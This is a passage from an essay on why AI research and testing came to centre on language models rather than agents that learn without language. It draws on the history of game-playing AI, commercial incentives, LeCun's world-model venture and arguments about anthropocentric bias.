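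One influence was research on libraries. In the 1960s, the Cranfield experiments compared ways of finding documents by checking the results against prepared test data, a method Pothos and Widdows see as a forerunner of today's machine learning leaderboards. Indexing documents by the words in them worked better than indexing by human experts, which dismayed the librarians.

Many of the best-known tests of language models are lists of questions with known answers. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. (Dan Hendrycks, its lead author, later led the work on *A Definition of AGI*.) An agent without language can't take this test. Even if a tester wired the four answers to four buttons, the XLand agent would presumably score about 25%, the same as guessing.

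Text-based tests are popular largely because they are convenient. A researcher can send the same questions to many language models and have the results the same day. Agents without language have no common format for inputs and outputs. The XLand agent, NitroGen and Vintix II all differ in both, so nobody can rank them on one test without rebuilding at least two of them. Without a shared test, progress in such agents is hard to see.

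### From games to text

For much of the history of AI, researchers often pursued general intelligence through games. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed chess as a good challenge because playing well seemed to require thinking. As Pothos and Widdows recount, he expected raw computing power to produce a weak player at best. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by computing power, and many people decided that chess required less intelligence than they had thought.

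Games became popular again with AI researchers in 2013, when DeepMind presented an early version of DQN. The same algorithm could learn many Atari games, which made it look like a step towards something general. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of games, websites and other programs for measuring and training an AI's "general intelligence". In 2017 AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing against itself, without examples of human play. "Reward is enough" and the XLand agent appeared in 2021, so at least some leading researchers still expected general intelligence to come from agents that learn by acting.

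DeepMind's later agents show the shift towards language. The XLand agent used no language. Gato, in 2022, trained partly on text. The first SIMA agent, in 2024, took instructions in English, and SIMA 2, in 2025, was itself a version of a language model. AdA and Dreamer's third version, both from 2023, still did without language. But by January 2026 the leading companies' predictions about general intelligence were mostly about language models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected such models to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AI was already beginning to pass human level.

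OpenAI's projects suggest one reason for the shift towards language models. By 2019 it was working on both OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and the GPT series of language models. Despite all its practice, OpenAI Five could play only that game. GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI hadn't trained it separately for each task. Anyone looking for generality had a good reason to prefer GPT-3. But the comparison isn't quite fair to agents without language, because OpenAI Five trained on only one game. An agent trained in many very different worlds might have done better.

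An agent that learned without language would have been much harder to train, because nobody had the worlds to train it in. People have put trillions of words online, about nearly every subject they care about, but almost no recordings of the commands their brains send to their muscles. DeepMind had to generate XLand's games with software, and NitroGen depended on players who happen to display their gamepads on screen. Text has an advantage partly because language is a compact way to record knowledge, and partly because of what people chose to record.

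A field's concentration on one method is weak evidence that the method is best. In the 1970s and 1980s, most AI researchers worked on systems of explicit logical rules and neglected neural networks. Pothos and Widdows note that in 1988 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert still described the 1970s as a "golden age" of research on representing knowledge. Neural networks later overtook those systems, and today's language models are neural networks.

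### Money

Language models are also easier to sell than most agents without language. Much office work consists of reading and writing, and a company can offer a chatbot to millions of people without building robots. Kahn reports that Cognizant, a consulting firm that sells AI services, estimated that existing AI could unlock about $4.5 trillion in US labour productivity. An agent that plays a thousand video games has no comparable market, even though researchers may learn something about intelligence from it.

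LeCun thinks this has made the industry too uniform. Kahn quotes him as saying at Davos that it is "completely LLM-pilled" (LLM stands for large language model) and that companies in Silicon Valley are "all digging the same trench". He left Meta partly because it had decided to focus exclusively on such models and spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres. He says language models have succeeded because "language is easy". AI can pass the bar exam, he says, but there are still no household robots, because the physical world is much harder to predict.

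This is compatible with the Commission's position. Language could be relatively easy for a machine to learn and still give it an unusually wide range of abilities. In that case, it would make sense to concentrate on language first, even if LeCun is right that language won't be enough.

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models from video. Its models should predict events at a more abstract level, closer to objects and concepts, so that a machine can plan by working out the consequences of its actions. Predicting every pixel of the next frame would waste effort on details such as the exact movement of leaves. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, puts AMI's first round of funding at a reported $1 billion, which is very large for a new company but small beside what Meta alone decided to spend on language models. Along with Sutton's company, Oak Lab, AMI shows that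 some investors are willing to fund an alternative to language models.

Dina reports that LeCun argues for AMI by saying a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. As a comparison of raw data, this proves little, because video takes up so much more space than text. The argument is more plausible if it is about how objects behave, since people rarely write down that a cup stays where they left it. AMI's work could show how much a system can learn by watching. It wouldn't by itself produce an agent without language, because a world model still needs something to choose actions, and AMI could add language later.

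In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, whose company makes one of the leading language models, also named several gaps between AI and human-level intelligence: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. None of these is specific to language, and researchers who build agents without language have worked on all of them. Their work may therefore matter to general intelligence even if language models reach it first.

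### The charge of bias

Some philosophers think that people judge other minds by a flattering picture of their own. Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for this mistake, originally when discussing research on animals. The word combines anthropocentrism (treating humans as the standard) with confabulation (sincerely making up a false account of oneself). For example, someone might deny that an agent understands a game because it can't explain its moves, forgetting that most people are also bad at explaining how they ride a bicycle.

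Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two forms of anthropocentric bias. One is to conclude that a system lacks an ability when something unrelated kept it from showing that ability. The other is to dismiss a system's success because it didn't succeed the way a human would. The first applies to written tests. An agent that can find the shortest route through a building will fail a written question about routes only because it can't read the question.

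However, Millière and Rathkopf are concerned with unfairness to *language models*. Critics have often treated a language model's failures as proof that it can't reason, when something else caused them. For example, harnesses have a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores. Anthropocentric bias can count against language models as well as in their favour, so it can't by itself explain why they get so much attention.

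A bias towards verbal behaviour would explain more of the focus on language models. Pothos and Widdows argue that Western culture has long treated words as the mark of reason. For well over a thousand years, students of logic learned to classify humans as the rational animals. By the 1600s, people counted Leibniz's writings on calculus, but not his mine pumps, as part of his scientific work. Pothos and Widdows think idolising language made us especially vulnerable to the shock of fluent chatbots. We are probably also quicker to assume there is a mind behind a well-made sentence than behind a silent agent that moves cubes around.

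I think a bias toward language is part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain the timing. People valued language just as much in 2016, when AlphaGo became famous around the world without using any. If this bias had decided which systems researchers took seriously, game-playing agents would never have been a leading route to general intelligence. The bias more plausibly explains the choice of tests, where habits from schools and civil service exams carried over to machines.

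### The reply that language models do more

Defenders of the present focus can reply that language models get more attention because they can do more. The same model can write a program, explain a contract and comment on a photograph, and no existing system without language comes close to that range. Language models have also overtaken agents without language on some tests that contain no words, including the games in ARC-AGI-3. Bias can't explain those results, because the games score every player by the same rules.

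Good results attract attention and money, which lead to larger models and better results. Agents without language haven't received investment on that scale. But language models didn't begin with this advantage. In the late 2010s, research on games was at least as prestigious, and researchers moved to language because work on language was producing more general systems.

Users also have reason to prefer language models, because they can tell these systems what to do. Regulators have reason to pay attention to them, because a system that anyone can instruct is easier to use for purposes, good or bad, that its developer never considered. These are good reasons to pay attention to language models, but they concern usefulness and risk more than intelligence.

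The reply therefore justifies studying language models first, but not relying on tests that only they can take, because we might then miss an agent that had become general without language. The Commission's exception avoids this problem in principle, but someone would still have to show that such an agent can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and the usual benchmarks can't be used for that.
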